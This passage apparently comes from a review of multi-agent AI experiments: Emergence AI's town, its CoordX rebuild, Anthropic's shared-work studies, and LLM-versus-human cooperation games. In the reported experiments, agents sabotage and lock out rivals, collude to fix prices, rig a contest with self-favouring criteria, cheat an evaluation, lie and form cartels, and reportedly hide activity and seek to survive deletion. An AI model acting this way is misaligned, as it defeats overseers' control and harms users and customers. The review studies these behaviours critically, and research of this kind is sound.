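The model clearly affected how often agents committed violations, but agents running the same model also differed. Akkil and colleagues point out that Kade's role produced violations in 3.6% of actions with Grok in the Grok world and 0.07% with Claude in the Mixed world. Yet the three Gemini agents in the Mixed world, who had the same neighbours, had rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%. The conflict mediator had the lowest rate of the three, although its role called most openly for confrontation. A company that tested only one of these agents could have badly misjudged the model.

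### What the agents built

Agents could extend the town by writing new tools, and the prompt encouraged them to propose tools they lacked. A new tool needed a 70% vote and a code review before the administrator made it available to everyone. Agents added two tools across all five worlds. They used the Claude world's "phase transition scanner" six times and the Mixed world's auditing tool three times. Neither tool added much to what agents could already do, and neither reached the three users that Akkil and colleagues require to count a tool as widely adopted.

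The agents used the existing tools far more. In the Mixed world, at least three agents had used 82% of the standard tools, compared with 77% in the Gemini world, 73% in the Claude world, 56% in the Grok world and 21% in the GPT-5-mini world. The Mixed world also produced the most public writing, with 360 blog and billboard posts. It scored highest on both measures even though most of its agents died.

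No world gained a new agent. The survivors in the Mixed world acted on the administrator's incorrect record and spent several days preparing for Lux, who never appeared. Their preparations included a welcome protocol and a published letter.

Akkil and colleagues are more impressed by Lovely, which on day 12 published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged actions. The analysis cited earlier papers by agents in the town and made four predictions with probabilities. Lovely also laid bricks for a monument to agents who had died. Akkil and colleagues call the work by Lovely and Kade a self-organised research programme, but the prompt described scientific exploration as the town's "richest calling", blog posts raised an agent's influence, and Kade's role required it to publish its results. Their work does show that two agents could build on each other's results over many days. Akkil and colleagues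 did not check Lovely's analysis, so it is not evidence that the agents did good science.

### Stated limits and later work

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times but report only one run of each, which they consider representative. They write that the exact numbers varied but the general outcome stayed the same. Without figures from the other runs, readers can't judge how similar the runs were. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who rebuilt the town with Grok agents, found large differences between runs with identical rules and argue that such studies need several runs per condition.

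Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about which model is better and describe their observations as illustrations, not causal findings. They also acknowledge that they tested only one set of ten roles, that flagship models might behave differently, and that vote counts and crime tools are imperfect measures of governance and crime. These cautions are in tension with their conclusion that safety needs to be a property of the whole system, because that conclusion relies heavily on comparing the Mixed world with the others.

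The makers believe the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities, according to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*. The Grok logs don't fit this explanation, because the first punches came within hours and five agents had committed violations by the end of the first day. The prompt, the roles and the model are more likely causes of such early violence. Emergence AI also concludes in its post that future systems need formally verified safety architectures, meaning controls with mathematically proven properties. That may be true, but none of the five worlds tested such an architecture.

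In September 2026 the company released results from a second experiment, with seven worlds that ran for 16 days. This time the researchers staged shocks such as phishing attacks and disinformation. According to 杨's Chinese news report on the release, *AI模拟实验现失控行为*, agents in one scenario accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. The researchers also reported that agents developed a language that human observers struggled to understand, tried to hide their activities, and looked for ways to survive deletion when they thought people might end the experiment. The vote is the easiest of these to check because the town records every vote and message. Claims about hidden activity and attempts to survive need the kind of audit that removed more than half of the Mixed world's flags in the first experiment.

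## CoordX World, a re-implementation of the same town

Emergence AI published only one run of each of its five towns, so readers could not tell how much of the Grok town's violence and collapse was chance. In November 2026, Hyland-Wood and colleagues reported 79 runs of a town they rebuilt from the published material, in which a Grok model controlled every agent. They work at CoordX, whose technology can block forbidden actions and keeps a signed record of agents' actions that every party can check. They built the town to test that technology, but their runs are also good evidence of how much a simulated society can vary under fixed rules.

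### Rebuilding the town

The engine, the program that ran the original town, is not public, but Emergence AI had released the prompts, the ten agent profiles, the constitution and logs of the agents' actions. Hyland-Wood and colleagues asked for the engine on 30 October 2026 and had no reply when they finished their paper a month later. They copied most of the released text word for word and used the logs to fill gaps. For example, the original paper mentions 20 types of relationship but names only four, and they found 14 in the logs.

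| | Emergence World | CoordX World |
|---|---|---|
| Grok model | Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | Grok 4.20, without reasoning |
| Tools | more than 120 | 39 |
| Places | more than 40 | 25 |
| Length of a run | 15 days | two or three game days |
| Published runs per condition | 1 | 3 to 5 |

The older Grok model was no longer available, and the smaller town saved money. The researchers made the time-based rules five times faster to fit the short runs, so a fully charged agent ran out of energy in six game hours. Each agent took one turn per game hour and died after ten hours at zero energy.

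The researchers then tuned the town until it behaved like the original Grok town. Every agent died from lack of energy in the first two pilot runs, so the researchers added work shifts that paid credits. For the second study, they also added a reward for crime. They tried several reward sizes and kept the smallest that produced at least ten crimes per game day.

The violence in the rebuilt town therefore does not independently confirm the original result, although Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe their baseline runs as reproducing it. The two results also match only loosely. Most crimes in the rebuilt town were intimidation, the mildest kind, while the original had more punching and theft. Even after tuning, the rebuilt town had 191 crimes across five three-day baseline runs, or about 1.3 per agent per day if nobody died, compared with more than 4 in the original Grok town.

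A single sentence can badly distort a simulation rebuilt from a written description. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) rebuilt a published game in which 24 agents earn points by choosing the same letter as their partner. The original prompt told the model to answer as an outside observer predicting a player's choice, and the agents settled on the letter M in 7 of 20 runs. When the prompt addressed the model as a player instead, they settled on M in all 20 runs and reached agreement three times faster. Six other changes, such as the format of the agents' memories, made no detectable difference. CoordX World avoided some errors of this kind by copying the released prompts, but they could still occur in rules that Emergence AI had described only in prose.

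### Three runs with the same rules

The first study included three baseline runs, in which nothing enforced the law. One had 33 crimes, and seven of the ten agents survived. The other two had at most 4 crimes each, including one with none, and at most three agents survived in either. A reader who saw only one of these runs could have found a violent town where most agents survived or a peaceful one where most agents died. Neither result fits the usual account of the original Grok town, in which violence and extinction went together.

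Another condition recorded the agents' actions but enforced nothing, so it should have behaved like the baseline. Its three runs had 3, 3 and 20 crimes. Fixing the random seed does not remove this variation, because the seed controls only the engine's random choices and the language model can still answer the same prompt differently.

With a spread this wide, an average over three runs is very imprecise. The three baseline runs average 12 crimes, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average) of about 10. Thirty runs with the same spread would reduce the standard error to about 3. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) used 30 runs for a simulated technology forum. It calls reliance on single runs a critical limitation of earlier work and treats the variation between runs as something to measure.

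It is often unclear how many runs a study did. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 published simulations and could not determine the number of runs in 37% of the cases scored. One person did all the scoring, so the figure is approximate. For Emergence World, Hyland-Wood and colleagues write that Emergence AI ran one world per model, but Akkil and colleagues report several runs of each.

### Dying with credits to spare

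Many agents in the first study died with credits left. They kept working but stopped recharging, although a recharge cost only one credit. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found the same pattern in the original town's logs. This pattern is better evidence that the two towns behave alike than the violence is, because they did not tune CoordX World to produce it.

In one run, the town collapsed even though the system blocked every crime. Seven of the ten agents died from lack of energy. For the second study, the researchers added low-energy warnings and an automatic recharge for any agent that reached zero while holding credits. With these changes and crime still blocked, no town collapsed in five runs. An agent's survival in such a town thus depends partly on whether the harness warns it about low energy or recharges it automatically, so a death count alone is poor evidence of how well a model can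 look after itself.

### Anchor and the script

One agent, Anchor, committed 827 of the 917 crimes in the second study. In the 21 runs where crime was possible, Anchor averaged about 39 per run, while each of the other nine agents averaged about one every two runs. All ten used the same model. Anchor's profile, taken from the original town's conflict mediator, opens with "You manufacture productive conflict" and lists physical confrontations among Anchor's methods.

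The reward for crime does not seem to explain Anchor's behaviour. Anchor already committed most of the crimes in the first study, before the researchers added the reward. Agents earned Influence for crimes such as punching and intimidation. Influence was one of their four needs and also raised their pay for work. In the second study, the researchers switched off the effects of Influence in some runs, and crime fell in three of the six comparisons and rose in the other three.

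But the profile alone doesn't produce this much crime either. In the original experiment, the same profile led to three violations when Anchor ran on Gemini in the Mixed world, and to none when it ran on Claude in the Claude world. Town Hall proposals are also among the methods in the profile, and on the first day in the Claude world Anchor proposed the law that research claims must be testable. Both agents were following their instructions, but the models chose different ways to create conflict. (The towns also differed in their rules and neighbours, so the comparison is rough.)

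A crime rate for "Grok" is therefore a rate for Grok playing these ten characters. The town might be far more violent with two Anchors and almost peaceful with none. Hyland-Wood and colleagues didn't test either version, or other models in the rebuilt town. Giving Anchor's profile to each agent in turn, with several models, would help separate the effect of the profile from that of the model.

Controlled experiments confirm that the wording of a character description can matter this much. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They described the same strategic character either plainly or more descriptively, in 30 runs each. The copies cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain version and 23.0% with the descriptive one. The effect varied by model. Across the formats they tried,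 the largest gap was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Interaction between agents often made the effect larger. The same rewording changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against opponents that followed fixed rules, compared with 75 when two copies played each other. The effect also grew for Claude and Gemini, but it shrank for DeepSeek. One likely cause of the increase is retaliation, since a copy that defects slightly more often gives the other a reason to defect too. One aggressive character could similarly influence its neighbours in a town of ten agents, although in CoordX World the other nine mostly stayed out of crime.

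### What reports and sanctions changed

The second study added two conditions in which the offender lost Influence if a report was proven. In one, the probability of proof depended on the crime, ranging from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. These are the rates at which such crimes lead to legal action in New South Wales, Australia. In the other, the record proved every correct report. The table shows totals across five runs per condition.

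| | No sanctions | Uncertain proof | Certain proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crimes | 191 | 267 | 260 |
| Crimes by Anchor | 152 | 249 | 251 |
| Crimes by the other nine agents | 39 | 18 | 9 |
| Reports | 3 | 43 | 11 |
| Proven reports | 0 | 17 | 11 |
| Crimes against agents who had reported | 0 | 28 | 33 |

Crime by the other nine agents fell by about half with uncertain proof and by about three-quarters with certain proof. Anchor's crimes rose by nearly a hundred in both conditions, so total crime went up. Some of the crime under sanctions was retaliation by offenders against the agents who had reported them. The rest of the rise may be chance, because the runs again varied widely. The five runs with certain proof had 2, 13, 33, 89 and 123 crimes.

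Agents had reported few crimes because they had to walk to the police station to do it. The third study let them report from anywhere, and the share they reported rose to about a third. With the record, 92% of reports led to proof, compared with 42% without it. Total crime was also lower with the record (118 crimes against 154, over five two-day runs each), but Anchor was still responsible for 86% of the crimes across both conditions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one game hour, which was the offender's next turn. The offender committed another crime after 49 of the 57 sanctions, and seven of the other eight sanctions came in the last two hours of a run.

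Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that sanctions did not deter the agent that received them. This is accurate, but the sanctions were too weak to be a good test of deterrence. By the researchers' own rough calculation, an agent gained 80 points of Influence by intimidating someone and lost 210 if a report was proven. Even if every report were proven, crime would lose an agent Influence on average only if agents reported more than 80/210 of the crimes, or 38%. They reported 33% in the third study and 4% in the second, so an agent that cared only about Influence would have had reason to continue. Anchor's written reasoning suggests a different motive, because it treated a report as more conflict and not as a loss of Influence.

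The cause of the drop in crime among the other nine agents is also unclear. They are unlikely to have learned from being punished, because Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions in the third study. But agents read in their prompt that a reported crime "is always proven" in one condition and "may be proven" in the other. Reading that proof was certain may have made them more careful. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of announcing it.

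### A bad record without consequences

Anchor's long record of proven crimes had no visible effect on its behaviour. In RepuNet, ratings supported a high level of cooperation, but a defector there could lose its partners, just as a miser in the donor game could lose future gifts. Anchor needed nobody's consent to intimidate a neighbour, and it didn't depend on others to survive because it could earn credits by working and spend them on energy. The work shifts that kept the agents alive probably made a good reputation less valuable.

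The agents could propose a vote to remove an offender, which would have given Anchor's record real consequences. In a fourth study, the researchers had a dishonest operator reject every complaint against Anchor's organisation, and Anchor committed 71 crimes over five runs. Agents in the other organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, though none succeeded. No agent proposed removing Anchor. Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that two days may be too short for agents to organise such a vote, so the result is only weak evidence that they would never do it.

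### Pre-registration and the authors' interest

All three researchers helped design the technology they were testing, which they declare as a conflict of interest. To limit its effect, they pre-registered their hypotheses and methods for each study before the main runs. They also published all 79 main runs and 16 pilot runs, including those that stopped early, and reported several failed hypotheses, such as their prediction that the towns without sanctions would have the most crime.

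Pre-registration is especially useful for experiments with AI agents because they are so easy to repeat. A researcher can try many prompts and models, then publish the combination that worked. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested whether an irrelevant number would shift a model's estimates towards it, as often happens with people. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, the results ranged from a strong effect to a strong effect in the opposite direction. Vaccaro argues that researchers should also disclose their pilot tests, since they may have chosen a prompt because it gave the result they expected. Hyland-Wood and colleagues disclosed theirs, so readers can see how they tuned the town.

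The pre-registered criteria were also easy to meet. With only three to five runs per condition, the studies used simple counts instead of significance tests. One hypothesis was that certain proof would lead to less crime than uncertain proof in at least three of five paired runs. If the two conditions were equally effective, this criterion would still be met half the time. In the second study, the hypothesis passed with exactly three pairs, although the totals were almost the same, at 260 and 267 crimes. In the third study, it passed with four pairs, and at least four would occur by chance about 19% of the time.

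## Anthropic's experiments with agents on shared work

Companies increasingly put several agents to work on the same code and the same computers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments based on this kind of work. Anthropic tested only its own Claude models. The oldest were Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 and the newest was Mythos 5, though Anthropic has since released newer models. The agents in a group were normally copies of one model, so most of the results come from self-play.

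### Building a game together

Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the team shared a forum and a code repository. To change the shared code, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only once someone merges it into the main version.

With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but the agents merged few of them. The changes often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because the typical agent kept to files it had written almost alone. Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes and shared more code than the others, though every model shared fairly little.

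Anthropic measures code sharing by the proportion of a file that other agents wrote, averaged over all the files an agent worked on, with more weight given to files the agent mostly wrote itself. If an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so a small edit to someone else's file barely raises the score. A reader's commentary, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, concludes that tiny edits can't make an agent look collaborative, but that is true only if the agent also has files of its own. An agent that worked on only two files and wrote 5% of each would score 0.95.

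All the games were bad. They did not run at human speed, and their interfaces were incomprehensible. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as CEO made little difference. A high merge rate therefore shows that agents stayed out of each other's way, but not that they made anything useful.

Agents did better on work that splits easily. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws and review one another's findings, while a separate agent made the final decisions. The Mythos Preview team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The team found three times as many flaws per token, but about half of them lay outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Within those directories, the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods,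 so each found many that the other missed.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger team that succeeded at a harder project in November. Its 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One lead agent assigned work to the other 999, which used a shared database to claim tasks and record finished work. In an earlier project on the same theorem, the first attempts had failed because the agents lost track of what had been done.

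The proof was also better suited to teamwork than the fantasy game. The agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the earlier project, and a program could check every step, whereas no program can determine whether a game is fun. The model was newer too, so the database and the hierarchy may explain only part of the success.

### Long collaboration in AgentWorld

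In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested collaboration among agents with different skills. Their 100 tasks take place in an online role-playing game and involve 3 to 20 agents over 25 to 55 rounds. In one task, a lumberjack supplies logs, a woodworker turns them into sticks, and a wizard needs the sticks to make a staff. Each agent acts once per round and knows about the others only from chat and from what it can see nearby. A program checks the result at the end.

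Shu and colleagues measured wasted effort by having a language model trace each success back from the action that completed the task, marking every earlier action that had helped. A person who repeated 84 of these judgments agreed with the model on 69.

| Model | Tasks completed | Useful actions, all tasks | Useful actions, completed tasks | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 32% | 61% | 11.0 |
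| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 29% | 65% | 26.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 21% | 57% | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 13% | 63% | 7.5 |

Shu and colleagues emphasise that less than a third of all actions contributed to success, even for the best model. However, they score every failed task as zero, even when the agents came close. When Gemini's teams succeeded, 61% of their actions helped, so the low overall figure mostly reflects the teams' failure on about half the tasks. All four models are small or older, so the results don't show the limit of what current agents can do.

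Chat more than doubled the share of tasks Gemini completed, from 22.9% to 52%. Giving silent agents a plan written by people did not help (they completed 17.6%), probably because they could not revise it when something went wrong. A single agent with all the skills and items completed 28.6%, but this comparison favours teams, since ten agents get ten actions per round and one agent gets one.

In another variant, one agent saw every message and coordinated the team, which raised success to 60%. That improvement may amount to only two tasks. Single runs of 100 tasks can't produce figures such as 22.9%, and most of the comparison figures fit a set of 35 tasks. Gemini's ordinary teams completed 19 (54.3%) of the 35 tasks that Shu and colleagues used for other tests. If the coordinated teams had the same tasks, they completed 21.

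GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages but came third. Shu and colleagues classified 61 faulty messages from Gemini's teams, and 38% were out of date or redundant. In one case, an agent asked about sticks for a staff that the wizard had already finished. Agents in the early attempts at the Fermat proof also lost track of finished work. Another 16% of the faulty messages from Gemini's teams confused the agents' roles, as when an agent asked the wrong teammate for coal.

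### Why copies of one model choose alike

Copies of one model that run in the same harness with the same instructions start with the same context (everything an agent has read so far). Only randomness in the model's output can then make them act differently, and it rarely changes a choice that the model strongly favours. When 30 agents started work on the game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

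The habit of choosing alike removes the protection against shared mistakes that a group usually provides. If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of making a certain mistake, all ten will make it in one case in ten billion, whereas ten agents that have the same 10% chance but always choose alike will all make it in one case in ten.

In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity. Agents with no means of coordinating wrote programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. The incentives resemble those in GovSim's fishery, because each agent gains by sending requests more often while the group suffers from the congestion. A mixed group might include some agents that send fewer requests, but copies of one model tend to flood the system together. Anthropic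 suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but notes that its success would depend on their instructions and their willingness to collaborate.

Similar habits can help agents at other people's expense. In a pricing game, three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each trying to maximise its own profit. In the standard version, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until little profit is left. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Vallinder and Hughes had given price-fixing like this as an example of unwelcome cooperation.

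When Anthropic removed the direct channels, the agents still matched prices to the penny using a public list. This is weaker evidence of collusion, because fierce competition would also drive sellers with equal costs to the same price. Prices that stayed well above wholesale would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic gives no profit margins.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents could talk to each other, but they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards. Players who always choose alike either all cooperate or all defect, so similarity makes the results more extreme. Whether those results are good or bad depends on which choice the model tends to make.

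A single event could also affect many copies at once. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson explains that agents can spread a harmful idea among themselves, or something in a shared environment, such as a company's code base, can trigger the same misbehaviour in all of them. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from another family.

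Anthropic acknowledges that real agents will probably be more varied, because they will have different contexts and won't all run on Claude. Agents in a group also don't always follow one another. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which agents working on mathematics problems shared a message board. Cheating emerged after one agent found a flaw in the evaluation system, but other agents later challenged the cheating without outside intervention.

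### Learning who lies

RepuNet prompted agents to rate their partners after every round, whereas Anthropic tested whether an agent keeps track of who is reliable without being told to. In each episode, a listener makes 10 to 15 decisions about a world it can't see, such as which of two routes to take. It relies on scripted reports from four scouts. Each scout covers part of this world, and the parts overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate about facts that matter to the decision, but the listener isn't warned that any source might be unreliable.

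Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, while "learn who lies" permanently ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. Suppose the southern road allows 50 km/h, and two honest scouts report 60 km/h for the northern road while the liar reports 20. "Trust everyone" gets an average of 47 for the northern road and wrongly chooses the southern one. "Learn who lies" excludes the liar's report, gets 60 and chooses the northern road. It also ignores the liar's later reports, including those that no other scout can check.

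In the routing task, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy as the liar lied more often, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Guessing between two routes would give 50% accuracy. Newer models generally closed more of the gap between trusting everyone and knowing from the start who the liar was.

These results suggest that some models build reputations unprompted, but a listener could also score well by discarding whichever report disagrees with the others, without remembering who sent it. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to check whether the listener still distrusts the liar when no other scout covers the same fact. The scouts were also scripted, so the test covers how agents use reputations but not whether they behave better to earn a good one.

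In *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, the reader objects that real sources may collude, and proposes a test with 30 to 50 sources in which a growing share tell the same false story. Even two colluding scouts out of four could defeat the learn-who-lies policy, because it would drop an honest scout if both contradicted it.

### Facts that only one agent knows

Groups can also fail when everyone is honest. In a *hidden-profile task*, the facts that all members share favour the wrong choice, and each member has only some of the facts that reveal the right one. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four have the same three points in favour of the first, and each also has a different point in favour of the second. Each agent prefers the first candidate, with three points to one, although the group as a whole has four points for the second.

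Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss and vote on decisions about hiring, investments and property, with the relevant facts divided among the agents. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. Each model ran 400 episodes, so the standard error is at most 2.5 points and the gap is far too large to be chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the other models could judge the evidence, but their groups failed to pool it.

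Most of the models scored below the 50% expected by chance because the shared facts misled them. The same thing happens to people, who tend to discuss what everyone already knows. The scores don't show whether agents kept their private facts to themselves or mentioned them and were ignored, and the two problems would need different remedies.

An agent that doubts everyone will resist the liar in the liar test, but in the hidden-profile test it may dismiss a colleague who has the decisive fact. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so it does not seem to be simply more trusting or more suspicious than the other models.

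### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic based its conflict experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. At first, none had any information about the others' existence, and each had enough control over the machine to undo the others' work. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

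Agents running on every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised their own work as a rival's. Some automated the sabotage so that it continued by itself.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. A dispute could be settled by force, when one agent locked the others out, by passivity, when all but one gave up, or by truce, when all three agreed to stop or to settle the matter another way. Mythos 5 had the highest share of truces, at 98% of episodes, followed by Sonnet 5. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

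The 98% figure describes only how the episodes ended, so it doesn't rule out sabotage by Mythos 5 agents earlier on. In some episodes, one agent locked the others out and won, then undid the lockout and negotiated. Anthropic notes that its Mythos models often used force before they made peace, and that more capable models can act forcefully more quickly.

Agents usually reached a truce after realising that the others had different instructions and were not hostile. They removed their harmful code, explained the conflict in notes and asked for a human to step in. Some apologised. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a contest to see which version of the program ran best. The agent using Rust, a fast language, looked for criteria that would favour it but appear neutral. The losers accepted the result and handed over the code. This ended the conflict, but the losers had abandoned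 their users' instructions, and some of those users might have preferred to be asked.

It is unclear whether Anthropic trained Mythos 5 to behave this way. *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that it did. Training can affect such behaviour. Anderson cites Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition in which Claude models lied and formed cartels. Anthropic traced this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. It left that training out for Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

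The figures also come from self-play. A truce needs all three agents to agree, so a Mythos 5 agent that shared a machine with two Opus 4.6 agents might reach one far less often.

Anthropic assigned the conflict in every episode, so these percentages are not rates of conflict in real workplaces. The real rate of sabotage would depend on how often agents receive incompatible instructions and how often they then escalate. If 1 in 1,000 shared jobs involved such instructions and half of those led to sabotage, the rate would be 1 in 2,000. The experiment provides evidence only about how often agents escalate, and only in one kind of job where they had unusually broad control of the machine.

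Developers include few tests of this kind in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to Anderson, the only multi-agent tests in them were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5.

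## Simulated people compared with real people

Anthropic's experiments were about how agents treat one another, so the agents didn't have to resemble people. In many other tests, a language model stands in for a person. Social scientists use models as players in experiments that would otherwise need hundreds of volunteers. Companies use *simulated users*, language models that play the customer while another model plays the service agent. Researchers have checked both kinds of stand-in by giving people the same tasks.

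### A human experiment with 1,229 students

The most detailed check on simulated players builds on an experiment in Aragón, Spain. For *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues recruited 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools. They placed 625 on a lattice, where everyone had four neighbours, and 604 on an uneven network, where people had between 2 and 16 neighbours.

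In each round, a student chose one action that applied to all neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 points each. A defector earned 10 from a cooperating neighbour, who got nothing, and two defectors got nothing from each other. A student with three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour earned 21 points by cooperating and 30 by defecting. The points were worth money, and students received between 2.49 and 40.48 euros.

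The students played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours and 59 with neighbours that the program shuffled each round. With fixed neighbours, cooperation quickly fell from about 60% to 40% and then slowly settled around 30%. The two networks gave nearly identical results, although theorists had expected the uneven network to support more cooperation.

A few students cooperated in more than 70% of the rounds and a sizeable group in fewer than 20%, with most in between. Many followed a pattern called moody conditional cooperation. After cooperating, they were more likely to cooperate again if many neighbours had also cooperated. After defecting, they paid little attention to their neighbours, and if anything cooperated less when more of them had cooperated.

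### Language models on the same networks

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) put an agent at every position on the same networks, with the same payoffs and numbers of rounds. They first tried nine open-weight models on the lattice with fixed neighbours, and the models cooperated at very different rates. They chose a version of Llama 4 for the main comparison because it came closest to the students. Its match on that lattice is therefore partly due to picking the best of nine, and the other three conditions are a fairer test.

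The table shows the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated. The spread is the standard deviation between players, in percentage points.

| Condition | Students, average | Agents, average | Students, spread | Agents, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Lattice, shuffled neighbours | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
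| Uneven network, shuffled neighbours | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

The agents' averages differed from those of the Spanish teenage students by 4 to 9 points. With fixed neighbours, the agents' cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as the students' did. This is a reasonable match for a model that wasn't trained to imitate them.

The agents were less accurate at predicting the effect of a change in the rules. Among the students, cooperation was about 8 points higher with fixed neighbours on both networks. Among the agents, it was 5 points higher on the lattice and 5 points lower on the uneven network. A researcher who had only the simulation on the uneven network would have concluded that fixed neighbours reduce cooperation.

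### How two groups can share an average

Suppose two groups of ten people each cooperate 40% of the time. In the first, four people always cooperate and six never do. In the second, everyone chooses at random in each round, with a 40% chance of cooperating. After 50 rounds, individual cooperation rates in the first group are either 100% or 0%, while nearly everyone in the second has a rate between 26% and 54%.

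Average cooperation would be nearly the same in both groups, but they would respond differently to almost any intervention. Removing the two people who cooperated least would raise cooperation to 50% (four in eight) in the first group but leave it at 40% in the second. A newcomer to the first group could use one round of records to find a partner who would keep cooperating. In the second group, the records would not help because everyone is equally likely to cooperate next time.

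The cooperation rates of the agents on the lattice varied only slightly more than those of identical players choosing at random would, while the students' rates varied much more. If identical players each cooperate at random with probability p for n rounds, the standard deviation of their individual rates is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the agents' average of 29.1% over 51 rounds, this gives √(0.291 × 0.709/51) = 0.064, or 6.4 points. The agents' actual standard deviation was 6.9 points, and the students' was 17.0.

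The agents reacted to their neighbours rather than choosing at random, but nearly all seem to have reacted in the same way. A reputation system tested on agents this uniform could look much less useful than it would be among people, whose behaviour differs enough for a record of it to be informative. RepuNet partly avoided this problem by giving half its agents altruistic profiles and half self-interested ones.

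The agents on the uneven network with fixed neighbours were almost as varied as the students, but possibly for a different reason. The agents had different numbers of neighbours, which could have led them to act differently, whereas the students' cooperation showed no clear trend with the number of neighbours.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also used the Wasserstein distance to measure the mismatch between individual agents and students. For two groups of equal size, this is the average gap in cooperation when each group is ranked from least to most cooperative and members of the same rank are paired. On the lattice with shuffled neighbours, the average gap between agents and students was 13.6 points. For players who cooperated at random, all at the students' average rate, it would have been 12.5. Such players would also have been closer to the students on the uneven network with fixed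 neighbours (7.4 points against the agents' 9.1). They had the advantage of starting from the correct average, but they are a very weak baseline for a simulation of human behaviour.

### Different rules behind the choices

The agents differed most from the students in how they responded to their neighbours. On the lattice with fixed neighbours, the agents' probability of cooperating typically differed from the students' by about 40 percentage points after cooperating and about 24 points after defecting, given the same share of cooperating neighbours. The agents often reacted more sharply to their neighbours than the students had. Twenty repeats of the simulation gave nearly the same response curves, so chance is not a good explanation for the mismatch.

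Some students may have played without a stable strategy, so the researchers replaced a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random. On the lattice with fixed neighbours, this made the round-to-round fluctuations more like the students' and cut the typical error after cooperation from 40 points to about 26, but the remaining agents still followed the wrong rule.

A simulation like this one might still help forecast average cooperation in a similar experiment. Using it to predict what happens when some neighbours change their behaviour would be risky, because that depends on the individual responses it gets wrong.

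### Adding parts until the agents match people

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) asked which parts of an agent's design are needed to reproduce human results. They used GPT-4o in the Concordia library. Starting with a simple agent, they added prompts one at a time and checked each version against two published experiments.

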